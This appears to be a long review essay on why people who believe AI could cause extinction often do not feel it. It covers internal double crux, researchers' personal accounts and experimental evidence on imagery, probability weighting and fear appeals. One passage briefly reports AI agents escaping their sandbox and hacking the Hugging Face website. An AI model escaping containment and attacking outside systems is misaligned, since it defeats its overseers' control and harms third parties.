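All these exercises assume that the explicit belief is right and the gut feeling should change to match it. Another person who answered the forum question disagreed, saying that either could be right, and that even the one that is mostly wrong could reflect something the other misses. They advised the writer not to crush one with the other. Internal double crux is a method for finding out what each gets right.

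CFAR staff developed it from double crux, which is for two people who disagree. The pair look for a smaller question that would change either person's mind about the main issue if they changed their mind about that. In the internal version, one person plays both sides and also chairs the discussion. A short guide, *Internal Double Crux*, lists four instructions, which the engineer might follow like this:

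1. *Find an internal disagreement.* One side of her thinks that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The other expects life to go on much as it always has.
2. *Operationalise the disagreement.* She turns it into something that the two sides would predict differently, such as whether AI systems will start doing serious things that nobody asked them to do.
3. *Seek double cruxes.* She finds that her calm side relies on the idea that software only does what its owners tell it to. If that is false, the calm side should start to worry. If it is true, the worried side should lower its 10%.
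4. *Resonate.* She imagines each answer being true, and checks whether both sides really would move.

Then she can look for evidence. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their sandbox, the closed environment they were running in, and hacked the website Hugging Face. A journalist at Fortune (2026) thought this gave the public a tangible example of AI going rogue. It would also give her calm side something to answer. If her calm side has a good answer, the exercise would leave her as calm as before and lower her estimate.

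A fuller description, also called *Internal Double Crux*, gives advice on chairing the discussion. The more urgent side should usually go first. Each side should have a name it would accept, so the engineer shouldn't call her calm side "denial". She may also need to translate if one side puts its case in words and the other has only pictures.

The description's best example is a classroom demonstration with a bowling ball hung as a pendulum. Someone holds the ball up to their face, lets go and stands still while it swings away and comes back. It can't rise higher than where it started, so it stops just short of their nose. Anna, who was about to try it, had one side that thought it was "obviously safe because physics" and another that was scared. When she let the scared side speak, she saw a mental video of herself leaning forward after letting go, which would have made the ball hit her.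 Her fear was about a real flaw in the plan, and she could fix it by standing straight against something solid.

She would have missed this if she had treated the fear as a leftover from a less scientific part of her mind, as a visitor to the Skywalk reasonably might. A person who feels calm about AI could also have a reason for the feeling. They might have heard about many disasters that never came, or they might believe there is nothing they can do. The first is a reason to check the estimate, and the second is a reason to look for something useful to do. More vivid images of death wouldn't help with either.

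The theory behind the method is too strong, however. According to the theory, when a person has contradictory beliefs or desires, at least one of the models behind them must be wrong or incomplete. But if a man wants to get good at running and never wants to leave the couch, for example, both sides could be right, since running would make him fitter next year and would be unpleasant this evening. Similarly, someone who has a 10% estimate but feels calm may not be mistaken if the calm is only about this week.

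Internal double crux also doesn't suit someone who has already decided which side should win. The forum writer wanted to cement a belief they took to be true. Sabien says deciding in advance spoils the process, because a person who hasn't accepted that they might change their plan isn't really listening to the other side.

Some users are enthusiastic. In *Internalizing Internal Double Crux*, one user says they solved several long-standing problems in two weeks, often in less than five minutes each, including a phobia of bees and flies and a belief that they were worth less than other people. They think the changes are permanent, but that is hard to know after two weeks. None of the problems involved AI, and in each case the user wanted to get rid of a bad feeling. Someone who can't feel AI risk wants to gain one, so the method won't necessarily help them.

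CFAR is more cautious about its techniques than its users are. It sorts them into five levels of confidence, and in *Double Crux*, Sabien gives the two-person method the lowest, "preliminary/tentative". CFAR has reported several hundred successes with that method, but a critic couldn't tell whether this meant that several hundred people liked it or that it had worked several hundred times. CFAR also doesn't know what happens when people learn its techniques only by reading about them. In its handbook, it compares this to reading about how to swing a tennis racket and guesses that usually "not all that much happens".

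Someone else recommended belief reporting to the forum writer. It was developed by Leverage Research, a group that studied introspection. *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024) describes the group's general method. Leverage's researchers had people say what they believed and wanted, built a model of those beliefs and goals, and used it to predict the effects of trying to change them. The engineer might find, for example, that she can easily say "AI could cause human extinction" but hesitates over "AI could kill my sister". She would then know where the belief stops feeling true, but she would still need a way to change that.

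### Meeting the systems themselves

Some people came to feel the risk without doing any exercise. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio describes how long this took him. He read an early version of fellow AI researcher Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument intellectually but hadn't "fully digested" what it meant emotionally for him and his career, so he carried on with his research and still felt good about it.

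When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he came to believe with 90% confidence that it would take 5 to 20 years. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* calls his reaction to ChatGPT "visceral" and says he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. By then he was thinking a lot about his grandchild, who was 20 months old when he wrote his account. On some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away.

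Unlike the writer who imagined the drinks party, Bengio reports acting as a result. He signed an open letter asking for more caution with systems more powerful than GPT-4 and started reading more about AI safety. But his explicit beliefs changed along with his feelings, so his story can't show how much the fear contributed. Learning that a danger may be 5 years away instead of 50 is a good reason to act sooner, even without fear. Accepting the risk also meant accepting that his life's work might have been harmful, a barrier most people don't face. He thinks people in his position find it easy to reach for reassuring arguments.

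Meeting a new system can also help people picture what they are worried about. Carlsmith had talked to Siri but didn't count it as the sort of thing people feared. When he tried to imagine a truly intelligent AI, he mostly drew a blank, because he thought anything he could picture would be science fiction. Then he spoke aloud to a smarter system, and it answered in a very human voice, as if they were on the phone. Afterwards he wondered what had been so hard about imagining "Siri, but smarter". He now expects AIs to appear on video calls as charismatic people, and he thinks anyone who would take machine sentience more seriously after hearing such an AI argue that it is sentient should take it more seriously now.

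Anyone can turn this into an exercise by choosing something they expect an AI to do in the next year or two and imagining it happening in front of them. Carlsmith's most vivid image came from a nightmare. He was at a crowded launch event for a new AI, which immediately wrote each guest a message so specific to them that no familiar kind of mind could have produced it. He read his, felt a cold shock and thought, "it's just like they said". He was frightened by what the system could do, although nobody had died in the part of the dream he remembers.

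He thinks that realising something is a separate skill from believing it, and that religions help people practise that skill with death, for example by smearing ashes on their foreheads or putting fruit on an altar for dead relatives. He tried to make his gut feeling about AI match what he believed, but only partly succeeded.

When someone says they finally feel the risk, it is worth checking which risk they mean. In February 2026 Hieu Pham, an engineer at OpenAI, posted that he could "finally feel the existential threat" from AI. In the rest of the post, quoted in The New Indian Express, he asks what will be left for humans to do once AI becomes "overly good and disrupts everything". That is a fear of humans having no purpose, which a person can feel strongly without fearing extinction.

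News of real incidents may affect people in a similar way to using the systems. In September 2026, a post by former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warning that AI could end humanity spread further than earlier warnings had. A Fortune journalist thought the Hugging Face attack had helped prepare people for it, but also mentioned growing worries about data centres and jobs. All of these were in the news at once, so the spread of one post isn't enough to tell which of them mattered.

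Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers and has done so since, but he still hasn't closed the gap between belief and feeling. In 2025 he told Bartlett that he could see the threat intellectually but hadn't come to terms with it emotionally. At 77, he wasn't worried for himself, but he didn't like to think about what could happen to his children. *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a BBC interview that January, quotes him as "very sad" about what AI has become.

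Other people also act before the feeling arrives. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when New York City had only a handful of official cases, a student there became convinced that hundreds of thousands of people were going to die. The student still didn't feel it in their gut when they emailed the university to ask for remote classes and, they think, phoned their parents to urge them to be careful at some big events.

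## Laboratory experiments on imagination, feeling and probability

The visualisation exercises rely on the testable claim that picturing a disaster arouses more emotion than thinking about it in words. Other experiments have tested how imagining an event affects people's choices and how likely they think the event is. The experiments involved diseases, electric shocks, money and awkward social situations rather than extinction by AI, so applying the results to AI means reasoning by analogy.

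### Images and words

Holmes and Mathews (2005), in *Mental imagery and emotion*, noted that people often assumed a special link between imagery and emotion with little evidence. They played participants the same short descriptions of unpleasant events, asking one group to imagine each event and the other to think about what the words meant. The imagery group reported more anxiety and rated new descriptions as more emotional.

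A second experiment had four groups, which either imagined unpleasant or harmless events or thought about them in words. Imagery raised anxiety more than words when the events were unpleasant but not when they were harmless, so the effort of imagining doesn't explain the difference. But after a ten-minute filler task, the groups no longer differed in how emotional they found the descriptions. If the drinks-party exercise works the same way, some of its effect could be gone before the person starts work.

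Holmes, Mathews and colleagues (2006) report in *Positive Interpretation Training* that the finding for negative material replicated. In later experiments, pleasant images also improved mood more than words did, which supports the forum respondent who prefers to imagine success. But in one study, people with more symptoms of depression got less pleasure from positive images, so imagining success may work worst for people who are already miserable about AI risk.

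A review by Holmes and Mathews (2010), *Mental imagery in emotion and emotional disorders*, describes three ways that mental images can arouse emotion. They can act directly on emotional systems in the brain that respond to sights and sounds. Imagining something also uses some of the same processes as seeing it, so people may react as if it were there. Images can also bring back memories of emotional events. Imagining a friend's face at a party could arouse emotion in all three ways. The phrase "misaligned superintelligence" may arouse less emotion because people have no face or sound to associate with it and no memories of encountering one.

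People also differ in how well they can form images. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reports that people who say they have vivid imaginations salivate more when they think about their favourite food, and can raise their heart rate more by picturing things. In one study, training in imagery strengthened people's bodily reactions to personalised scenes of anger and fear. This is a problem for the AI safety researcher who visualised a catastrophe to check whether they really believed in it, because someone who feels nothing may just be bad at picturing things.

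The subject of the image matters too. Experiments with monkeys give some support to PauseAI's suggestion that humans have innate fears which AI doesn't trigger. Monkeys raised in cages weren't afraid of snakes, but became afraid almost as soon as they saw another monkey react to one with fear. When researchers showed them a tape of a monkey apparently reacting the same way to a flower, they didn't learn to fear flowers. Hinton's tiger cub may be frightening because it triggers an innate fear.

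### Imagining an event and judging its likelihood

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. In the first experiment, which had 97 participants, students were more likely to predict a win for the candidate they had imagined winning, even though they had learned nothing new about either man's chances.

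Carroll explained this with the *availability heuristic*, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Imagining an event once makes it easier to imagine again, so it seems more likely. In other experiments, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to think these events were more likely to happen to them. Some studies have found that imagining an event repeatedly strengthens the effect.

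The same explanation predicts that an event should seem less likely if people try to imagine it and struggle. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this with an invented illness in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985). Some participants read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as muscle aches and severe headaches. Others read about symptoms that were hard to picture: an inflamed liver, a malfunctioning nervous system and a vague sense of disorientation. In each group, some people imagined having the disease and others only read about it. Imagining the easy symptoms made people think they were more likely to catch the disease, and trying to imagine the hard ones made them think they were less likely to.

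An AI catastrophe, like the inflamed liver, is hard to picture. Carlsmith struggled to imagine AI killing everyone, and that difficulty alone could have lowered his sense of the risk. Asking a sceptical listener to "just imagine" how AI would cause extinction may likewise leave them less worried than before if they can't picture it.

The drinks party could cause the opposite mistake. A virus killing a roomful of friends is easy to picture, so extinction by AI may start to seem likelier, although the person has learned nothing about AI. The guidance document's advice to write a detailed story of the catastrophe could push the estimate either way, depending on how good a storyteller the person is. Being unable to picture the catastrophe mostly reflects the person's imagination. To tell whether they have found a real problem, they can ask which step fails. They might not see, for example, how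 the system would get money without anyone noticing, which is an objection they can look into.

One of these experiments also changed what people did. Sherman and colleagues describe homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television, and who were later more likely to subscribe when they had the chance. This gives some hope that imagination can lead to action, but the homeowners had imagined using what they later bought. In the imagined drinks party, people watch their friends die, but they don't write to a politician or apply for a job in AI safety.

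### Feeling and probability

In several experiments from the 1970s, participants waited through a countdown, knowing how likely they were to get a painful electric shock at the end, while researchers measured their heart rate or sweating. Stronger shocks produced stronger reactions, but the probability made no difference unless it was zero. In one of these studies, people's hearts reacted much the same to a 50% chance of a shock as to a certain one. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear may depend more on whether something could happen than on how likely it is, because a mental image of a shock looks the same at any probability.

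Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argued that this affects what people will pay. They asked participants for the most they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a brief, painful shock. For the $20 loss, people would pay $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at 99%, so the price depended heavily on the probability, though it rose far less than 99-fold. For the shock, they would pay $7 at 1% and only $10 at 99%. So they disliked the near-certain shock less than the near-certain loss, but would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1% chance of the shock as a 1% chance of the loss.

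Another experiment by the same researchers did not replicate well. They asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When people imagined having a 1% chance of getting whichever they chose, 70% preferred the kiss, but when the outcome was certain only 35% did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a tiny difference in the opposite direction, with 47% preferring the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain. They didn't repeat the shock experiment, and FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate the original paper. The entry therefore includes no direct test of the $7 and $10 figures.

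Better evidence that emotion distracts people from probability comes from *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014). In the first study, 40 students said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as memory loss, insomnia and fever. They then chose between pairs of drugs, and between pairs of money losses equal to the amounts they had named. For example, a student who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia might choose between a 15% chance of fever and a 10% chance of insomnia. In the money version, she would choose between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. The average losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so the second option is better by her own prices.

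Students picked the option with the better average outcome 61% of the time for money but only 49% for side effects. On average, they switched their choice between the money and side-effect versions 46% of the time. Many seemed to look for the drug with the milder side effect and ignore how likely that effect was. In a later study, Pachur and colleagues tracked which information people looked at and found that people paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were side effects.

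Emotion may not be the only reason people neglect probability. *Valuing Money and Things* offers the simpler explanation that people can multiply 20 francs by 15% but can't easily multiply a fever by 15%. On that view, people would neglect the probability of even a dull outcome if it wasn't expressed as a number. Extinction is both hard to multiply and frightening to picture, so people would tend to neglect its probability under either explanation. But expressing the risk as a number of expected deaths might help if the problem is arithmetic, while calming down before deciding might help if it's emotion.

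An experiment with real shocks found much less distortion. Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007), in *A shocking experiment*, put 37 people in a brain scanner with electrodes on their left foot, and scaled the shocks to the strongest that each person could bear. After 120 trials in which they simply received or escaped shocks, participants made 60 choices, such as between a one-in-six chance of a strong shock and a one-in-three chance of a milder one. The researchers then estimated how much weight each person gave to a probability p, using a standard formula:

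w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

People weigh probabilities correctly if γ is 1, but give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little if it is below 1. The median was 0.685, so people treated a 17% chance of a shock as if it were about 23%, and an 83% chance as if it were about 70%. Real pain therefore distorted choices about as much as imagined money losses did in earlier studies, which had found values of 0.69 and 0.70.

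These results differ widely on how much worse a 50% risk seems than a 5% risk. In the table, the two rows for Rottenstreich and Hsee are estimates from a straight line drawn between the prices at 1% and 99%. The row for Berns and colleagues applies their formula to 5%, although the lowest probability they tested was 17%.

| | At 5% | At 50% | How many times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weighting | 5% | 50% | 10 |
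| Losing $20 (Rottenstreich and Hsee) | $1.70 | $9.50 | 5.6 |
| Real shocks (Berns and colleagues) | 11% | 45% | 4 |
| Thought of a shock (Rottenstreich and Hsee) | $7.10 | $8.50 | 1.2 |

The participants in the scanner may have done better because they saw two probabilities side by side in every choice and had just practiced a lot. Someone at home imagining a single terrible scene has nothing to compare it with. That situation is closer to the countdown experiments, in which probability hardly affected physical responses.

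So the same visualisation could frighten a person who puts AI risk at 5% about as much as one who puts it at 50%. It may still help someone whose gut feeling is that nothing will happen, because the countdown experiments did find a difference between no chance and some chance. But their fear won't match a 5% risk. If they let it guide them, they could go from ignoring the risk to acting as though the catastrophe were more likely than not, and the woman with the pension, for example, might withdraw all of it.

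Feelings of this kind also lead people to undervalue partial progress. In one study, people would pay considerably more to cut the risk of poisoning from an insect spray from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second cut is twice as large. Lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would not change the imagined party. Someone who relies on their fear to choose between projects might dismiss work that only lowers the odds and wait for a plan to eliminate the risk.

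It may be possible to combine images with numbers. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research on COVID-19 by Sinclair and colleagues (2021). In their main experiment, some of the 735 participants imagined a scenario involving the virus. The participants then estimated the risk of infection where they lived, and the researchers told them the real figure. People who had estimated wrongly changed their views of the risk, and imagining the scenario beforehand helped them learn more from the correction. The change was still there one to three weeks later, although the researchers measured beliefs and intentions rather than infections.

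Nobody can give the engineer a correct figure for AI risk. She could still write down her 10% before the exercise, then look at it again afterwards and compare it with other risks of the same size. That would remind her what she thought when she was calm, but it wouldn't correct her original estimate if it was wrong.

### Distance and single victims

Fear also depends on how soon something will happen. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who expected a strong shock in 12 minutes had lower heart rates than those who expected it in 3 or 6 minutes. In another, students could earn $1 by telling a joke in front of their class a week later. Nine agreed and 49 refused. When the time came, everyone could change their minds. None of the 49 volunteered, and six of the nine backed out, even though they had known all week what telling a joke involved.

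This bears on Carlsmith's advice to be about as worried now as one expects to be later. Some of the later worry may come from new evidence about AI, but some would come from nearness alone, as it did for the students. In a second version of the experiment, fear from an unrelated source also seemed to deter students. Only 6% of those who first watched two minutes of *The Shining* agreed to tell a joke, compared with 33% of those who hadn't. So dread from a visualisation exercise might affect unrelated decisions, and might even make someone less willing to speak publicly about AI risk.

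*Construal level theory*, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, may explain why people feel little about distant events. It holds that people think more abstractly about things that are unlikely or far off in time or space. In 2006 Wakslak and colleagues reported seven experiments in which people thought more abstractly about unlikely events than about likely ones. If that were right, it would help to explain why people feel little about a 10% risk of extinction, and imagining extinction concretely would be an obvious way to change that.

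Calderon and colleagues (2020) closely repeated two of the seven experiments. The originals had 20 and 34 participants, and the new versions had 115 and 120. Neither new version found the effect, and across all the available studies, the effect was smaller in those with larger samples. They advised against treating unlikelihood as a kind of psychological distance until someone shows that it is one. The shock experiments don't depend on this theory, and people may still find the far future hard to care about for other reasons.

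The advice to "zoom in" on a few friends rather than think about all of humanity resembles the *identifiable victim effect*, people's tendency to give more to help one named person than to help many anonymous ones. In an experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people who had earned $5 for filling in a survey could donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of Rokia's story.

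Later evidence is much weaker. A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. The effect was clearest for a single poor child shown in a photograph. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated part of the 2007 work with about 1,000 people and found no effect. Charity experiments therefore give little support to the imagined party exercise, though it might still work because it involves friends the person already loves rather than photographs of strangers.

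### Imagining the future and choosing

Some evidence that people need feelings to choose well comes from patients with damage to the front of the brain. In a card game described by Loewenstein and colleagues, players drew from safe decks and from risky ones that sometimes carried heavy penalties. Healthy players sweated slightly just before drawing from a risky deck. The patients didn't, and after a penalty they went back to the risky decks sooner than healthy players did, even though they wanted to win. This fits the idea that knowing about a danger isn't enough to make people avoid it. However, the brain damage may have affected the patients' choices in some other way, and the healthy players learned their fear from losses in the game, while nobody can learn to fear extinction by experiencing it.

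Researchers have tried to produce useful feelings about the future through *episodic future thinking*, or imagining a specific future event in detail as if living through it. A participant might imagine a holiday six months away, then choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum in six months. Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit (2022) combined 174 results from 48 articles and found that people who did this became more willing to wait for the larger sum, a moderate effect of 0.44 standard deviations. The effect remained after they corrected for unpublished failures, and it was larger when the events were vivid, positive and connected to the choice.

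For AI risk, it matters whether people imagine good or bad events. Liu and colleagues (2013) found that imagining good events made people more patient, while imagining bad ones made them less patient. Bulley and colleagues (2019) found that both made people more patient, but neither changed how much risk they took. The evidence for imagining a good future is therefore clearer than the evidence for imagining a catastrophe. Most of the choices in these experiments were about waiting for money, and willingness to wait for a reward doesn't show that someone would give up a career.

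Hershfield and colleagues (2011) used pictures so that participants didn't have to imagine their older selves. People put on virtual-reality headsets and looked into a virtual mirror, where they saw either their present face or a digitally aged version. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 between several uses. Those who had seen the older face put $172 into a retirement account, more than twice the $80 that the others put in, although most of the money still went to other uses.

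The aged portrait shows people someone who will benefit from their sacrifice, whereas a picture of extinction shows them that nobody will be there. The portrait would give the woman of 45 with the pension a reason to keep saving, while the party would give her a reason to stop. It might help her more to imagine herself on an ordinary day in 2050, in a world that dealt with the danger. That image is vivid and positive, and she could connect it to a decision about her work. This suggestion is an extrapolation from the published experiments.

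Fear for oneself may not carry over to decisions made for others. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, more anxious people avoided risk more than less anxious people did when choosing for themselves, but not when choosing for a hypothetical other person. The study didn't try to frighten anyone. Still, most of the value of reducing extinction risk goes to other people, so the result is a reason to doubt that making people afraid for themselves would help much.

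### Repeating the scene

Therapists use a method much like the drinks-party exercise to reduce fear. In *imaginal exposure*, a patient closes their eyes and describes a feared or traumatic event in the present tense, including what they see, hear and feel. They repeat this many times, and often listen to a recording at home between sessions. Trials have found that treatments based on this method reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Patients learn that they can think about the event without anything terrible happening, and that the distress doesn't last forever.

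Someone who imagines their friends' deaths every morning could learn the same thing, because each time they open their eyes, their friends are fine. Therapy sessions are long, and therapists stop patients from avoiding the worst moments, so a half-hearted minute at home may do much less to reduce fear, or to build it. The forum respondent's theory that repetition ties emotion to an abstract idea could be right for the first few attempts and wrong by the fiftieth. A person could find out which was happening to them by keeping a diary of how strong the feeling was each time.

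Repeatedly imagining a catastrophe might widen the gap between belief and feeling rather than close it. If it made the catastrophe seem more likely but also less upsetting, the person would end up with a higher risk estimate and less fear. Experiments have found each effect separately, in different settings, but they don't show that both would occur together with AI.

Fear that has faded can come back. Animals that have learned to fear a tone because a shock follows it stop reacting when the tone keeps sounding without the shock, but they can become afraid again after a rest or another shock. Someone who has grown used to imagining an AI disaster might likewise find it frightening again after a real incident such as the attack on Hugging Face.

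## Experiments on whether fear leads to action

If the imagery exercises make the engineer afraid of AI, they have closed the feeling gap, but she may still do nothing. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether fear leads to action, mostly by testing *fear appeals*, which are messages that try to change behaviour by arousing fear of a threat. These messages have urged people to brush their teeth, give up smoking or get vaccinated.

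### The tetanus booklets

In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) gave students one of two booklets recommending a tetanus injection. The mild one described the disease dispassionately. According to a retelling by the consultancy Anecdote, the frightening one dramatised what can happen to people who skip the injection and included graphic pictures of catheters and tracheotomy scars. Some students also received a specific plan for getting the injection, with a campus map.

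The frightening booklet improved students' opinion of the injection and strengthened their intention to get it, but only the plan made them more likely to turn up. Anecdotally, 3% of students without the plan had been vaccinated after a month, and the figure usually quoted for students with it is 28%.

Those percentages represent very few people. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) lists 59 students in the study who hadn't been vaccinated before. If the percentages refer to them, and about half got the plan, then 28% is eight students and 3% is one.

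Most of the students presumably knew where the campus clinic was, so the plan probably worked by making them decide when to go. Leventhal and colleagues report that students also needed some fear before they acted, but that more fear added nothing. This suggests that a sober account of the risk, paired with a definite plan, could do as much to get the engineer to act as a terrifying account.

Few protective actions are as easy as a tetanus injection, which takes a few minutes, works, and protects the person who gets it. Nobody can offer the sleepless father anything comparable for AI risk.

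### Controlling the danger or the fear

The father became frightened, couldn't think of anything useful to do and stopped reading the news. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, tried to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail in this way. Her theory, the *extended parallel process model*, has people react to a message in two steps:

1. *They judge the threat.* They consider how serious the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message and never get as far as asking what they could do.
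2. *They judge their efficacy.* If the threat seems large, they ask whether the recommended action works (*response efficacy*) and whether they are able to do it (*self-efficacy*).

According to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short summary of the theory, people who see a large threat try to control the danger if they also see something they can do about it. If they see no way to reduce the threat, they control their fear instead, and may do so by denying the risk or distancing themselves from it emotionally.

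The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work in health and development, gives the example of an anti-smoking advert that shows only the threat. It expects the advert to work on non-smokers, who can respond by continuing not to smoke. It expects the advert to fail with smokers, because those who doubt they can quit feel afraid but don't believe they can act on the fear.

The father is like those smokers. He already rates the threat as high, so imagining his daughter's death in more detail would not change the judgement that is holding him back. On Witte's theory, it would probably make him avoid the subject more. He needs someone to show him an action that might help.

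The engineer may be calm because she has never felt the threat, in which case vivid images might help. Or she may have felt it years ago, seen nothing she could do and calmed herself down, in which case the images could make things worse. One way to find out would be to offer her a useful task first and see whether she becomes more concerned. If she does, her calm was probably a way of coping.

Witte also argues that fear itself leads people to reject a message, while their judgements about the threat and their efficacy lead them to accept it. If she is right, trying to feel more terror may be a mistake, and the civil servant who read a report and calmly changed jobs did not need to be more afraid.

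### How much frightening messages change

Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples from 127 papers, covering 27,372 people. Most samples compared people who received a more frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the more frightened groups scored 0.29 standard deviations higher. That means a random person from the more frightened group would score higher than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

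The average hides some large differences between kinds of message:

| Kind of message | Effect (standard deviations) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Assures people that the action works or that they can do it | 0.43 | 92 |
| Gives no such assurance | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stresses only how serious the harm is | 0.23 | 125 |
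| Stresses only the person's own risk | 0.43 | 20 |
| Stresses both | 0.39 | 78 |

These comparisons are between experiments that also differed in other ways, so they don't prove that adding an assurance to a given message would double its effect. But they suggest that fear is more useful for getting someone to send one letter than for keeping them working on AI safety for ten years.

The rows about seriousness and personal risk are relevant to the drinks-party exercise, which makes the harm very vivid but gives people no information about their own risk because it leaves out the probability. Messages that stressed only seriousness improved attitudes and intentions, but they may have had no effect on behaviour on average.

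In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. The estimated difference was slightly negative (−0.05), with a wide margin of error. This is evidence against the forum writer's hope that more terror would lead to more effort, though messages meant to be more frightening may not always have frightened people more.

Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how afraid people felt. In those, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation but raised the outcomes (what people thought, intended or did) by only 0.30 standard deviations.

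The results would probably look weaker if every experiment had tracked behaviour. About four-fifths of the samples had outcomes measured on the same day, before people had much time to act. The tetanus study counts as a success for fear in this collection, with an effect of 0.60 among the unvaccinated students, because Tannenbaum and colleagues entered its results for attitudes and intentions. More fear made no difference to whether students got the injections.

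A 1965 experiment in the same collection tested something close to the advice to "zoom in" on family and friends. A frightening message about a threat to the listener's family improved attitudes by 0.84 standard deviations. The effect was 0.01 when the threat was to the nation and −0.52 when it was to the listener. Each comparison had fewer than 30 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

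### The dispute about efficacy

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's efficacy, and that measured what people did rather than what they said. Only six qualified. In these, raising the threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high, and raising efficacy changed it by 0.71 when the threat was high. Neither changed behaviour when the other was low.

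On this reading, frightening the father would achieve nothing until he had something to do. He is already frightened, so giving him something to do could achieve a lot. *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues, 2014) went further and concluded that the experimental evidence weighs against using threatening health information. Tannenbaum and colleagues disagree. They found that messages without any assurance still had a positive effect, though a smaller one, and found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired.

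Individual experiments support both sides. Smalec and Klingle (2000) tested messages urging people with bulimia to seek help. The frightening version raised the outcome by 1.40 standard deviations when the message described asking for help as easy, but lowered it by 0.60 when the message described asking as difficult. Each comparison had only 22 people. In a much larger experiment by Chu (1966), with 713 people, fear helped at every level of efficacy. The effect was 0.36 when efficacy was low, 0.52 when it was medium and 1.71 when it was high.

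Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked at the two kinds of efficacy separately. They combined 158 comparisons of intentions or behaviour, excluding attitudes, with 19,736 people in total, and found an average effect of 0.31. Messages that said the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't mention it. Telling people they could do it made no difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without).

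That is bad news for anyone campaigning about AI. It's easy to assure the father that he can write to his member of parliament, but he doubts that the letter would do any good, and nobody can honestly promise him that it will. A campaigner could still show him a case where letters changed a politician's vote, which would be better than telling him how easy it is to write one.

The finding about self-efficacy may not last, because Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of assurance separately. Telling people they can do something is also different from teaching them how. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Albarracín, who worked on both of the large meta-analyses, recommends against relying on fear alone and expects that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

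So researchers on both sides would tell a campaigner to pair any frightening message with an action that works. They still disagree about whether fear without such an action changes behaviour at all, and new experiments have been slow to settle the question. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviews 54 experiments, most of them published between 2021 and 2023, according to the Communication Initiative. Yet it lists actual vaccination among the outcomes that researchers have neglected.

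Fear may also work unusually well in messages about health. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection concerned health, and the effect for cancer was 0.55. For messages about the environment or society, it was only 0.06. People who act on a cancer warning protect themselves, while people who recycle or campaign about AI mostly protect others, and each person contributes very little. The 0.06 figure comes from only 11 comparisons, but a much larger experiment has since tested climate messages in 63 countries.

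### Intending and doing

Even if fear makes someone intend to act, they may not follow through. In a 2006 meta-analysis described in *Implementation Intentions* (Prestwich, 2015), Webb and Sheeran combined 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36.

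Surveys make the link between intention and action look closer than experiments do. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* gives a correlation of 0.53, but surveys include many people who already have the habit. Someone who gives to charity every month will say they intend to give next month, and they will. That tells us little about whether someone who had just been persuaded to give would do it.

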